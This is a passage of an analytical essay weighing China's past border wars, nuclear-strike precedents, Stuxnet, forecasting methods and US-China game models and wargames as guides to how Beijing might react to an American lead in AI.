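A word like "encroaching" can make the first answer look stronger than it is. Indian soldiers in 1962 stood on land that China claimed, but an American company that trains a better model at home takes nothing from China directly. Chip restrictions fit the word better, since Washington imposes them to hold China back. But in that case China's grievance is the restrictions, and it can respond by making its own chips or restricting its own exports, without attacking anyone's data centres.

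The estimate of success has the least support. The border wars themselves had mixed results. China stopped India's advance, but it faced a larger Soviet threat after the 1969 ambush and did not get Vietnam out of Cambodia in 1979. More importantly, a Chinese commander in the Himalayas could see whether an outpost had fallen, but none of the wars shows whether damage to a computing centre would hold back an AI programme.

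The idea that the fighting can be kept limited relies heavily on the 1962 war with India and the 1969 clashes with the Soviet Union. It fits poorly with Korea, the only one of the four conflicts fought against the United States, which killed nearly 200,000 Chinese by China's official count. Treating the four as one record makes it easy to combine the resolve China showed in Korea with its light losses in the Himalayas, although no single war had both.

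The best-supported analogy concerns how Beijing justifies force morally. It described its operations in 1962, 1969 and 1979 as counterattacks in self-defence, and it would probably describe an operation against American AI the same way. This pattern helps predict what Chinese officials would say after an attack, but it is much less useful for predicting whether China would attack, because governments of all kinds claim self-defence.

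An American official would also have to decide which policy the analogy supports. If China attacks when it feels it is losing, the United States could slow its AI development, reassure Beijing, conceal its progress or fortify its data centres. An official who already prefers one of these conflicting policies can cite the border wars in its favour, as supporters and opponents of many policies have cited the Vietnam War.

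### Experiments on analogies

Khong's evidence comes from real decisions, which many influences shaped at once. Psychologists have tested some of the same ideas in experiments that change one factor at a time.

Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) reports three studies. In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. In the third, 42 political science students recommended how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small neighbour.

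Students read descriptions of the same crisis that differed only in incidental details. Some descriptions had refugees in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. Others had refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, which recalled Vietnam. Students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention, although the building's name and the refugees' transport had no bearing on whether intervention would work.

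The samples were small and the students had nothing at stake, so the study cannot show how large the effect would be in a government. It does show that a resemblance can influence a recommendation even when it is irrelevant. Coaches judge players for a living, so their results suggest that experience does not fully protect people from this effect.

In a larger study, *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (1992), Spellman and Holyoak examined what people do once they have accepted an analogy. They surveyed 122 students in California in the two days after the Gulf War began in January 1991. They asked the students to suppose that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler, and then to match Bush, the United States, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia with people and countries from the Second World War.

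The United States has no obvious counterpart in the Second World War analogy. It could be Franklin Roosevelt's America, which supplied much of the Allied equipment, or Britain, which opposed Hitler earlier. Of the 42 students whose answers were complete and clear enough to compare, 34 (81 per cent) matched Bush to the leader of the country they chose for the United States. Students who cast Bush as Roosevelt usually cast the United States as its wartime self, while those who cast him as Churchill usually cast it as Britain. The choice also affected other matches. Among students who found a match for Saudi Arabia, half of those who had cast the United States as itself chose Britain, but none of those who had already used Britain for the United States did.

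In a follow-up experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but each stressing different people and countries. Two were meant to separate leader from country, for example by praising Churchill's leadership and America's contribution as a nation. Students who read these versions still mostly kept leader and country together. Across all four groups, 44 of the 50 students with clear answers (88 per cent) did so. But the histories did affect which leader and country they chose, so a true but selective account of the past was enough to change what the analogy meant.

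Spellman and Holyoak told the students to assume the analogy, so their results show how readily people fill in the rest of a comparison once they have accepted one part of it, not whether anyone believed the analogy. Comparing a rival's AI breakthrough to China's border wars leaves people a lot to fill in.

The analogies imply very different risks because each puts the United States in a different position. In the 1962 analogy, it is in the position of India, a poorer country with exposed outposts. The data centres correspond to those outposts, and a limited attack looks feasible. In the 1969 analogy, it is in the position of the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower with a growing army nearby. In the Korean analogy, the United States keeps its own role, superintelligence corresponds to the army nearing the Yalu, and a Chinese attack means a major war. Each analogy is coherent, but that is no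 evidence that any of them is true.

Analogies can also make a policy more convincing to the public. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) found in three studies with 4,444 participants that leaders' use of historical analogies raised Americans' confidence in those leaders' foreign policy decisions. However, the effect may not hold in every country. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) tested excerpts from speeches in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared his country's war with events from his listeners' own history. The excerpts stirred emotions in every country studied but raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel. A politician who invoked China's border wars might therefore gain some support, but that support would not test whether the wars predict China's reaction to a rival's AI breakthrough.

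### Resemblance and shared cause

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) offers a way to explain why some analogies are better than others. She distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect things. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to do work, whether or not both are cylindrical. Gentner calls comparisons that rest on attributes alone "mere appearance" matches, and says they can be appealing but explain little.

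People who draw an analogy do not carry over every relation. When an atom is compared to the solar system, the sun is hotter and more massive than a planet, but people transfer only the difference in mass to the nucleus and the electron, not the difference in heat. Mass is part of a connected system of relations that includes the force of attraction and which body revolves around which. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. Her overview, *Analogy* (2025), gives causal relations as a typical example of what connects such a system.

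In a simplified version of her notation, the main claim of the border-war comparison would be:

CAUSE [GAINS-ON (rival, China), ATTACKS (China, rival)]

The rival can be India or the United States, and the gain can be an outpost or an AI model, but the causal connection has to be the same. To say only that China is a Communist state that has attacked its rivals before is to rely on resemblance. The analogy is much stronger if it rests on a shared cause, for example that a lasting loss of relative power gave China's leaders a reason to attack and would do so again.

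But Gentner's theory concerns how people interpret analogies, and her rules depend on the structure of people's beliefs, not their truth. An analogy can have an excellent causal structure and still fail because the supposed cause did not produce the earlier event or is missing from the new case. An analyst therefore has to check each step in the causal argument.

Three of those links are the conditions of the commitment problem: Beijing must expect a lasting loss, think that an attack would prevent it and find the cost bearable. Suppose an analyst gives each condition a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. Suppose also that the border wars persuade the analyst that China would attack in 80 per cent of cases where all three hold. The overall probability is then:

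0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10

If the wars proved that China always attacks under these conditions, the 0.8 would become 1, and the result would rise only to 0.125. If new evidence established all three conditions, the result would rise to 0.8. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more study of the old wars might add little. Most of the uncertainty is about AI and what Chinese leaders believe about it.

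Another difficulty is that people probably think of the border wars mainly because they involve China. Spellman and Holyoak cite earlier experiments showing that surface similarities largely determine which precedent people remember, while deeper structure matters more once they start comparing cases. Someone looking for states that feared a permanent loss of power would find examples from many other countries.

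It is debatable whether nationality is a superficial feature here. The same party has ruled China since 1949, and if its institutions have passed on a habit of striking before a position gets worse, then it matters causally that both cases involve China. But China is now far richer than it was under Mao or Deng, and its army has not fought a major war since 1979. The comparison is better than a mere resemblance because it has a causal argument behind it, but that argument still mostly assumes that the same causes would operate in the AI case.

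### Why people need analogies anyway

Policymakers seem to rely on analogies even when a crisis looks new, though critics sometimes write as if they could do without them. In 1996 the political scientist David Houghton tested this with a case that seemed to have no precedent. In November 1979 Iranian militants took the staff of the American embassy in Tehran hostage. Many officials in the Carter administration considered the crisis unique, yet they drew on a wide range of earlier events, such as North Korea's capture of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and Israel's rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976. The *Pueblo* case favoured patience, since its crew had come home alive after long negotiations, and Entebbe favoured a raid.

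AI is at least as unfamiliar as that crisis was, so people will probably reason about it in the same way. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* accepts that analogies are unavoidable. It recommends treating them as the start of an inquiry and comparing several cases at once, so that no single case frames the question. Forecasters have turned this into a formal method called structured analogies.

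Richard Neustadt and Ernest May developed practical checks in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) explains that they wanted officials to separate what they knew about a situation from what was unclear and what they presumed. When someone raised an analogy, the officials would list the similarities and differences. If they could not find at least three of each, May advised further discussion.

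The first exercise is more revealing than the second when applied to the border wars. The known facts are that China fought these wars and that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. The size of the American lead and the power it would bring are unclear. The comparison therefore depends mostly on presumptions, chiefly that Beijing would see the lead as lasting and would expect an attack to work.

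Counting likenesses and differences is too easy a test for an analogy. China's border wars and a rival's AI breakthrough share a ruling party, a strong rival and a possible fear of decline. They differ in that AI involves no disputed land, the targets would be inside the United States, and China now has a far larger nuclear arsenal. Counting three of each does not show which ones matter. Ball made a good list of differences in 1964, and it changed very little.

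Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a current presumption, which they called Alexander's question. An analyst who could not answer it for the border-war comparison would not really be making a prediction. Internal Chinese assessments that the AI gap was becoming permanent, or military exercises that rehearsed attacks on computing infrastructure, could support the comparison. Continued heavy investment in catching up would count against it.

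Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John F. Kennedy and his advisers examined the analogies that came up and dropped several, including Suez and the Berlin blockade. A comparison with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor persuaded Kennedy not to begin with an air strike on Cuba. Donato warns against crediting the peaceful outcome only to good use of history. It is also a single case that Neustadt and May could choose knowing it had ended well, so it illustrates their method better than it proves that the method works.

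### Predicting another government

Nearly all this research concerns officials choosing their own country's policy or students answering questions, whereas an analyst who uses the border wars is trying to predict what a foreign government will do. Analysts usually have more time than officials in a crisis, and a small number of experiments suggest that experienced decision-makers behave differently from students. However, unlike a football coach, who eventually finds out whether a player was any good, analysts have had no chance to learn from their mistakes, because nobody has yet seen how a government responds to a rival's decisive lead in AI.

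Even if the border wars are a poor analogy, they could still help predict China's behaviour if its leaders believe the comparison. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay argues that history is valuable partly because it reveals how other countries' leaders see the world, and it mentions China's memory of a "century of humiliation" by foreign powers. In October 2020, at a ceremony marking the seventieth anniversary of China's entry into the Korean War, Xi said that invaders had to be addressed in a language they understood. The speech is some evidence that the Korean War still matters in Beijing, but anniversary speeches are a poor guide to what leaders say when deciding whether to fight.

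Jervis's work suggests looking at what Xi lived through. Born in 1953, he was an infant when the fighting in Korea stopped and nine years old during the war with India. After China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979, he worked as a secretary to Geng Biao, a senior defence official. In 1996 he held office in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups in response to Chinese missile tests. He may have concluded that China should avoid fighting the United States until it was stronger, or that it should never again let itself fall so far behind. Outsiders have little evidence about which conclusion he drew.

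## The case for other comparisons, or for none

Instead of starting with China's wars, one could look at how governments have reacted when a rival gained a powerful new technology. Several have faced this since 1945, usually over nuclear weapons. Some waited or raced to catch up, and a few bombed or sabotaged the rival's programme. These cases reveal little about the habits of the Chinese Communist Party, but the leaders involved were worried about a technology, as they would be with AI, rather than about territory.

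### The atomic monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that the world is entering a similar period with AI.

Ferguson's argument starts with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic expected others, including foreign programmes, to match it within six to 18 months, so the United States would have such a model at least six months before China. In May 2026 Anthropic also urged Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson thinks Xi might reasonably expect the Americans to use their advantage before China finished building up its forces. China may therefore be thinking of "getting its retaliation in first".

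Ferguson thinks China's most obvious first move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most sophisticated chips. China might do this without invading or blockading the island, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving Washington to decide whether to fight over that. He adds that the American war with Iran had used up munitions needed to deter China. He also doubts the old threat to destroy TSMC's factories in a Chinese takeover, because America's lead in computing power depends on them.

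Ferguson's argument differs from the border-war argument in what China fears and what it would gain. In Fravel's account China fights because it is losing a dispute, whereas in Ferguson's it acts because it expects an American attack. That is closer to preemption, although Ferguson does not claim that an attack is imminent. Controlling TSMC would also give China chips as well as deny them to the Americans, so the move would be partly a way to catch up.

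Ferguson calls the comparison with the 1940s "admittedly imperfect". The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic expected its own lead to last 18 months at most. A more serious problem is that Stalin, who faced a real monopoly, did not attack the United States. He poured resources into building his own bomb and used spies inside the American project to speed up the work. Taken by itself, the precedent suggests that a state in China's position would try to catch up.

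Ferguson attributes the peace during the American atomic monopoly mainly to Harry Truman's self-restraint, and he sees much less restraint in Washington today. His warning therefore depends more on a difference between the two periods than on their similarity. Stalin also had other reasons to avoid war. The war with Germany had devastated his country, and he had no good way of striking American industry. The monopoly was also less overwhelming than it sounds, because the United States was slow to build bombs and probably had no more than a few dozen in 1947.

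The Berlin blockade, which Ferguson does not discuss, is probably the closest event of those years to what he expects over Taiwan. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. The Soviets had the local advantage despite the American bomb, and they left the Americans to decide whether to start shooting. The Americans flew in supplies instead, and Stalin lifted the blockade after 11 months. The quarrel was about the future of Germany, so the blockade is not evidence that the American nuclear monopoly provoked him, but it shows that a state without the most important weapon of its time may still put pressure on an exposed place near its own forces.

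There is also some reason to wonder how much the nuclear comparison contributed to Ferguson's conclusion. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that in March 2026 he was already citing the Iran war to suggest that Chinese leaders might not wait for an American strike. He may have found two good reasons for the same worry, or a precedent for a view he already held. A state visit to Washington and a summit in Shenzhen in the months after his June paper count slightly against his belief that a crisis over Taiwan was closer than most experts assumed.

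He proposes arms control for AI. He says the Soviets, his precedent, were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up, but he thinks China needs to talk sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The AI dialogue that Beijing agreed to in September is consistent with this, though it involved no limits on anyone's models.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The atomic monopoly is a single case, but there are more cases to study of states attacking a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) examined pairs of countries for each year from 1941 to 2000. They recorded when one country attacked the other's nuclear facilities and when it seriously considered doing so, because a list of attacks alone would leave out governments that felt the same fear but held back.

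They found that attacks, and serious plans for them, were more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, or the two had very different foreign policy interests. They argue that all three make a rival's bomb look more threatening.

Nobody has run this model on AI, and its three factors would not all make a Chinese attack more likely. China and the United States have widely divergent interests and fought each other in Korea, though that was more than 70 years ago. But the United States, which leads in AI, is a democracy, and in the nuclear data autocracies' programmes were the ones that attracted attack. Beijing may not find American democracy reassuring. A bigger problem is that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, while an American AI laboratory is in a country with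 thousands of them.

Most of the attacks on their list also took place during wars already under way. Allied commandos and bombers hit a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft struck Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. A government already at war has much less to lose by launching such a raid than a government at peace.

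In one of the best-documented cases of restraint, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not. John F. Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, explore whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage and other options, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The Soviet Union also considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites, in 1969.

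Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would change too little to justify the risks of attacking China's nuclear facilities. An attack might miss some of them, he argued, and would delay the program by a few years at best. On 15 September, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked American strike, and the president agreed. China tested its first bomb a month later.

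The Americans had seen the test site from the air but still misjudged the programme. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought China would not have enough before the end of the year. The bomb used uranium instead, from a plant whose progress they had underestimated. A strike on the facilities that worried them most might not have affected China's first bomb.

This case resembles the AI problem in that a great power watched a hostile rival approach a weapon that would permanently reduce its freedom of action, and had time to attack first. Unlike China in an AI crisis with the United States, that power was also far stronger than its rival. If the stronger side decided that an attack would harm its interests too much and achieve too little, a weaker one has more reason to reach the same conclusion. The counterargument is that American leaders could tolerate a Chinese bomb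 because they had so many of their own, whereas Beijing would lack that reassurance if it believed that superintelligence could disarm it.

Israel chose to attack, bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and its government claimed the raid had saved the country from an Iraqi bomb. Historians disagree about what the raid achieved. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no fully committed weapons programme before the raid. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began one in secret, with far more money and staff, and a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

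Defenders of the raid reply that it forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder, and that the Gulf War stopped the work before it was finished. Both accounts may be right, since an attack can delay the technology and also strengthen the will to acquire it. Anyone planning an early strike on American AI companies would face the same risk, because the United States might respond by turning a commercial race into a wartime government project.

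The most recent case is Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. International inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium when the bombing began. They lost access to the bombed sites and in the following months could not determine where the uranium had gone.

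By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Ferguson observes that the Americans could kill the country's supreme leader and wreck its armed forces, yet could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed with threats and a few drone attacks. The later war had other aims too, so it does not prove that the 2025 strikes failed. But any comparison between Iran and AI should include it, because the country under attack retaliated at a chokepoint, where its military weakness mattered least.

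### Sabotage without a war

A government can also damage a programme without admitting it. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had caused centrifuges at Natanz to fail. Experts and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges around that time, but its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

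Stuxnet did not lead to open war. American prosecutors later blamed hackers working for Iran's government for cyberattacks on American banks, so Iran may have retaliated with cyberattacks of its own. Jon Lindsay (2013) argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that the operation required the resources of a powerful state and achieved only modest results. China has such resources, so Chinese sabotage is easier to imagine than a Chinese air raid on Virginia.

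Stuxnet probably fits the most likely form of Chinese action better than any border war does, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often states attempt sabotage or how often it works. Outsiders know about Stuxnet because the software spread beyond its target and researchers analyzed it. An operation that stayed hidden, or that the victim mistook for bad engineering, would be missing from the data.

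### Where the replacements fall short

The table sets these cases beside the border wars on the four questions that divide people about AI.

| | Could the threatened side see the danger? | How fast did the balance shift? | What was there to attack? | What was the nuclear risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's border wars | Usually: troops, outposts and alliances were visible | Over weeks or months | Forces and positions at or near the border | Serious against the United States and the Soviet Union, slight against India and Vietnam |
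| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Yes: the bomb was public, and Soviet spies had reported on it earlier | Suddenly, though the stockpile grew slowly | Plants deep inside the United States, largely out of Soviet reach | One-sided, since only the United States had bombs |
| Strikes on nuclear programmes | Partly: buildings were easier to find than intentions or hidden material | Over years | A small number of large sites | Low for the attacker, since the target had no bomb |
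| Stuxnet | Partly: international inspectors visited the plant | Over years | Machines at one known plant | Low, for the same reason |

None of the cases in the table matches AI well. The atomic monopoly comes closest in who was involved, because it is the only case in which the threatened side was a great power trying to catch up with a leader whose territory it could barely reach. But it ended after four years without a Soviet attack. The strikes on nuclear programmes provide many more attacks to study, and they resemble proposals to bomb data centres because both target buildings. However, the attackers were usually stronger than their targets or already at war with them. Stuxnet's method, cyber sabotage, is the most plausible one to use against a rival's AI, but its results are the least certain.

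The replacements share several of the weaknesses that critics find in the border wars. There are few cases, and their differences may matter more than their similarities. Nobody knows when Iraq would have built a bomb without the raid on Osirak, just as nobody knows what India would have done in 1963 if China had not attacked. The answer also depends largely on the choice of case, and analysts can cite 1949 or 1964 if they expect restraint, or 1981 or 2025 if they expect force.

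Nuclear history also lacks the one advantage of the border wars, which is that Chinese leaders made the decisions. In the nuclear cases described here, the governments that decided whether to attack were in Moscow, Washington, Jerusalem, Baghdad and Tehran. Someone who believes that the Communist Party has passed down its own way of using force could fairly object that these cases leave out what matters most. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reasons instead from great powers in general, which he says have sometimes fought preventive wars when a rival threatened to overtake them. That gives him more cases than either the border wars or nuclear history, but they have even less in common.

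Some writers would drop the comparison with weapons. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding compares AI with electricity and other technologies that transformed whole economies. He argues that countries gained lasting advantages by spreading such technologies widely, which took decades. If he is right, there may never be a breakthrough for China to forestall, and the sensible response to an American lead is to adopt AI faster. Ding's comparison works well if AI's main effect is economic, but is less helpful if one model could suddenly disable another country's defences, a possibility that worries Ferguson.

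### Forecasting from several cases

If every case is flawed, an analyst might do better to use several. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a way to do this. Experts read a description of a conflict and a list of decisions the parties might make. Each expert wrote down similar past cases, rated their similarity to the conflict, and noted which listed decision matched each case's outcome. An administrator then took the decision matched to the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast.

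The eight conflicts were real but little known, ranging from a nurses' pay dispute to a quarrel over river water that had brought troops to a border. Experts who gave only their opinion were right 32 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for guessing. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Those who could think of at least two cases, and had direct experience of the one they considered closest, were right 60 per cent of the time.

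Green and Armstrong also tested the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. In *Role Thinking* (2011) they found that naval postgraduate students who tried this predicted the parties' decisions correctly 31 per cent of the time. Groups who acted out the conflict, with each person playing one of the parties, reached the real parties' decision in 60 per cent of cases. An earlier comparison by Green (2002) included game theorists, who did better than people using unaided judgement but much worse than role-players.

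| Method | Correct forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 28% |
| Experts imagining themselves in the other side's position | 31% |
| Experts giving an unaided opinion | 32% |
| Game theorists | 37% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Groups acting out the conflict | 60–64% |

The studies used partly different sets of conflicts, so small differences between rows mean little. Each study also covered only a handful of conflicts, so a method that happened to suit two of them would look good overall. Still, the results count against a common way of arguing about China, in which one experienced person thinks hard about what Xi would do.

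Forecasters who use structured analogies assume that comparable cases exist, that the outcomes of those cases are clear, and that the options they consider include the decision actually made. The first assumption is doubtful for a rival's AI breakthrough. The best-performing group of forecasters had direct experience of a similar conflict, but hardly anyone alive has helped decide whether to attack a rival great power's most important technology.

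A small difference in the ratings can also change the forecast. Suppose an expert rates the 1962 war with India 7 out of 10 for similarity to an American AI lead, the atomic monopoly 6 and Osirak 4. The forecast is a limited attack, as happened in 1962. If the expert lowers the war's rating to 5 because AI involves no disputed land, the atomic monopoly becomes the closest match and the forecast changes to no attack. But critics can see exactly which rating to dispute, and averaging over many experts reduces the effect of one eccentric rating.

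### Working without a precedent

An analyst who thinks no historical case fits can instead specify what each side wants and work out what it would do. Philip Root (2026) does this for the race between the United States and China, using a series of game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated.

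In this example with invented payoffs, each country either holds back or sabotages the other's AI programme. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States holds back, China gets 5 by sabotaging it and 3 by holding back. If the United States sabotages China, China gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. Sabotage is better for China either way, and the same is true for the United States, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Root reaches a similar result, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

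In standard game theory, repetition can rescue cooperation, because a country that cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. Let each period be worth d = 0.9 of the one before, as in the earlier example of the commitment problem. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − d) = 30. Cheating once and facing sabotage from then on is worth less:

5 + d × 1/(1 − d) = 5 + 9 = 14

A breakthrough could undo this. If sabotaging the other side at the right moment secured a decisive weapon worth 30 instead of 5, cheating would bring 30 + 9 = 39, and fear of losing future cooperation would no longer be enough to prevent it. Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes to his models, and finds that each makes the competition less stable.

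He finds more room for cooperation when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of the technology or letting it spread to others. In the invented example, suppose that any sabotage lowers both sides' payoffs by 3 because it makes the race more reckless. If the United States holds back, China then gets 2 by sabotaging it and 3 by holding back too. Each country now does better by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, but sabotage is still the better choice if it expects sabotage.

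Root's models assume two unified players, but real decisions would also involve companies, rival agencies and party politics. The results also depend on the payoffs, and nobody knows how much Chinese leaders would value a lead in AGI or how much they fear losing control of the technology. Another model from RAND assumes that governments decide whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, so it needs the same missing information. These models also rely partly on analogy. Root notes that people developed game theory as a tool of nuclear strategy, and he uses it because people have compared AGI with nuclear weapons.

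Role-playing did better than game theory in Green's tests, and RAND has tried role-playing too. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when either country might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow the other's progress towards AGI. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND presents its lessons from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses.

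Breakwater is the most direct attempt to study how China would react to a rival's AI breakthrough. It assumes that participants will respond to a simulated American breakthrough roughly as leaders would respond to a real one. Green could check his role-players' decisions against what happened, because the disputes they acted out had already ended. Breakwater has no outcome to check against yet, so we cannot assume that Green's accuracy figures apply to it.

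Games are also biased. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, warns that players' backgrounds affect the results in ways that are hard to measure, and that players are much more inclined to act than real decision-makers. A government can do nothing for months, but a player with one afternoon usually wants to make a move. This would tend to make attacks look more likely than they are.

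Who plays China in a simulation also matters. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If Americans had played both sides, the misunderstanding might never have come up.

In a separate series of RAND exercises, players avoid the problem by considering only what the United States should do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which players took the roles of senior American officials during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Their preferred responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a runaway AI. Rich Girven writes that RAND has run 52 such sessions across nine scenarios, and describes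 their goal as preparedness rather than prediction. That goal supports the strongest argument for using no precedent at all, which is that a government unable to forecast Beijing's reaction can still work out what it would need to know, and whom it would need to call, under several possible reactions.

Even so, the games offer some mixed evidence on whether a rival's progress in AI makes leaders more aggressive. For *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games in 2023 as a randomised experiment. They varied how advanced the rival's AI was and found no observable effect on the strategies players chose. But in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, which confronts players with a Chinese crash programme for advanced AI, those who thought the first country to succeed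 would gain a major advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

The two results are compatible. The CSIS games dealt with military uses of AI in a crisis, and a rival with better targeting software is still a familiar kind of rival. The RAND players considered a technology that might settle the competition permanently. If the difference between the games reflects more than their design, then how advanced a rival's AI is may matter less than whether leaders think being first would be decisive. In a later paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of nuclear attacks, argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how close anyone is and may miscalculate.

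## Whether the threat would be visible

If governments cannot tell how close a rival is to AGI, as Kreps warns, then AI differs sharply from the border disputes that led China to war. Before each war, China's leaders could see what the other side was doing, even when they misjudged its reasons.

### What Beijing saw before it fought

South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel on 1 October 1950. Two days later China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops followed. They did so within a week, and newspapers reported their advance while Chinese troops prepared to cross the Yalu.

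In 1962 Chinese soldiers watched India's new posts at close range, and in July they surrounded one in the Galwan valley. On 12 October Nehru told reporters that he had ordered his army to free Indian territory, and China attacked eight days later. The Soviet and Vietnamese moves were nearly as public.

| Conflict | What Beijing could see | What it had to guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korea, 1950 | South Korean and then American troops north of the 38th parallel | Whether they would stop at the Yalu |
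| India, 1962 | Dozens of new posts, some behind Chinese positions | Whether India also wanted to loosen China's hold on Tibet |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | More Soviet divisions near the border, troops in Mongolia, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia the year before | Whether Moscow would treat China as it had treated Czechoslovakia |
| Vietnam, 1979 | A published treaty with Moscow and an army taking over Cambodia | How far the Soviet Union would go to defend Vietnam |

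Even when China could see a rival's troops, it could misjudge the rival's intentions. The political scientist John Garver has argued that Mao and his colleagues were largely wrong about Nehru's plans for Tibet, and that their mistake helped cause the 1962 war. Beijing also did not always wait for proof. In early December 1978, more than two weeks before Vietnam began its invasion of Cambodia, China's army had orders to prepare for war with Vietnam. But Vietnamese troops were already gathering at the Cambodian border, so Chinese planners had visible evidence to go on.

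The record also includes one scare over a threat that Beijing could not see. In October 1969, after months of Soviet hints about a nuclear strike, China's leaders feared that Moscow would use the new border talks as cover for a surprise attack. Mao and other leaders left the capital, and the defence minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on high alert. The Soviets did not attack, and China went ahead with the talks. This is mildly encouraging, since China panicked over a hidden threat but did not attack. However, China could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, so it would have gained little by striking first.

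### What it could see of American AI

Some parts of an AI programme are about as easy to find as an army camp. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its cooling equipment and the power lines that feed it, often during construction. Companies tell investors how much they spend. Anyone with access to a released model can test it.

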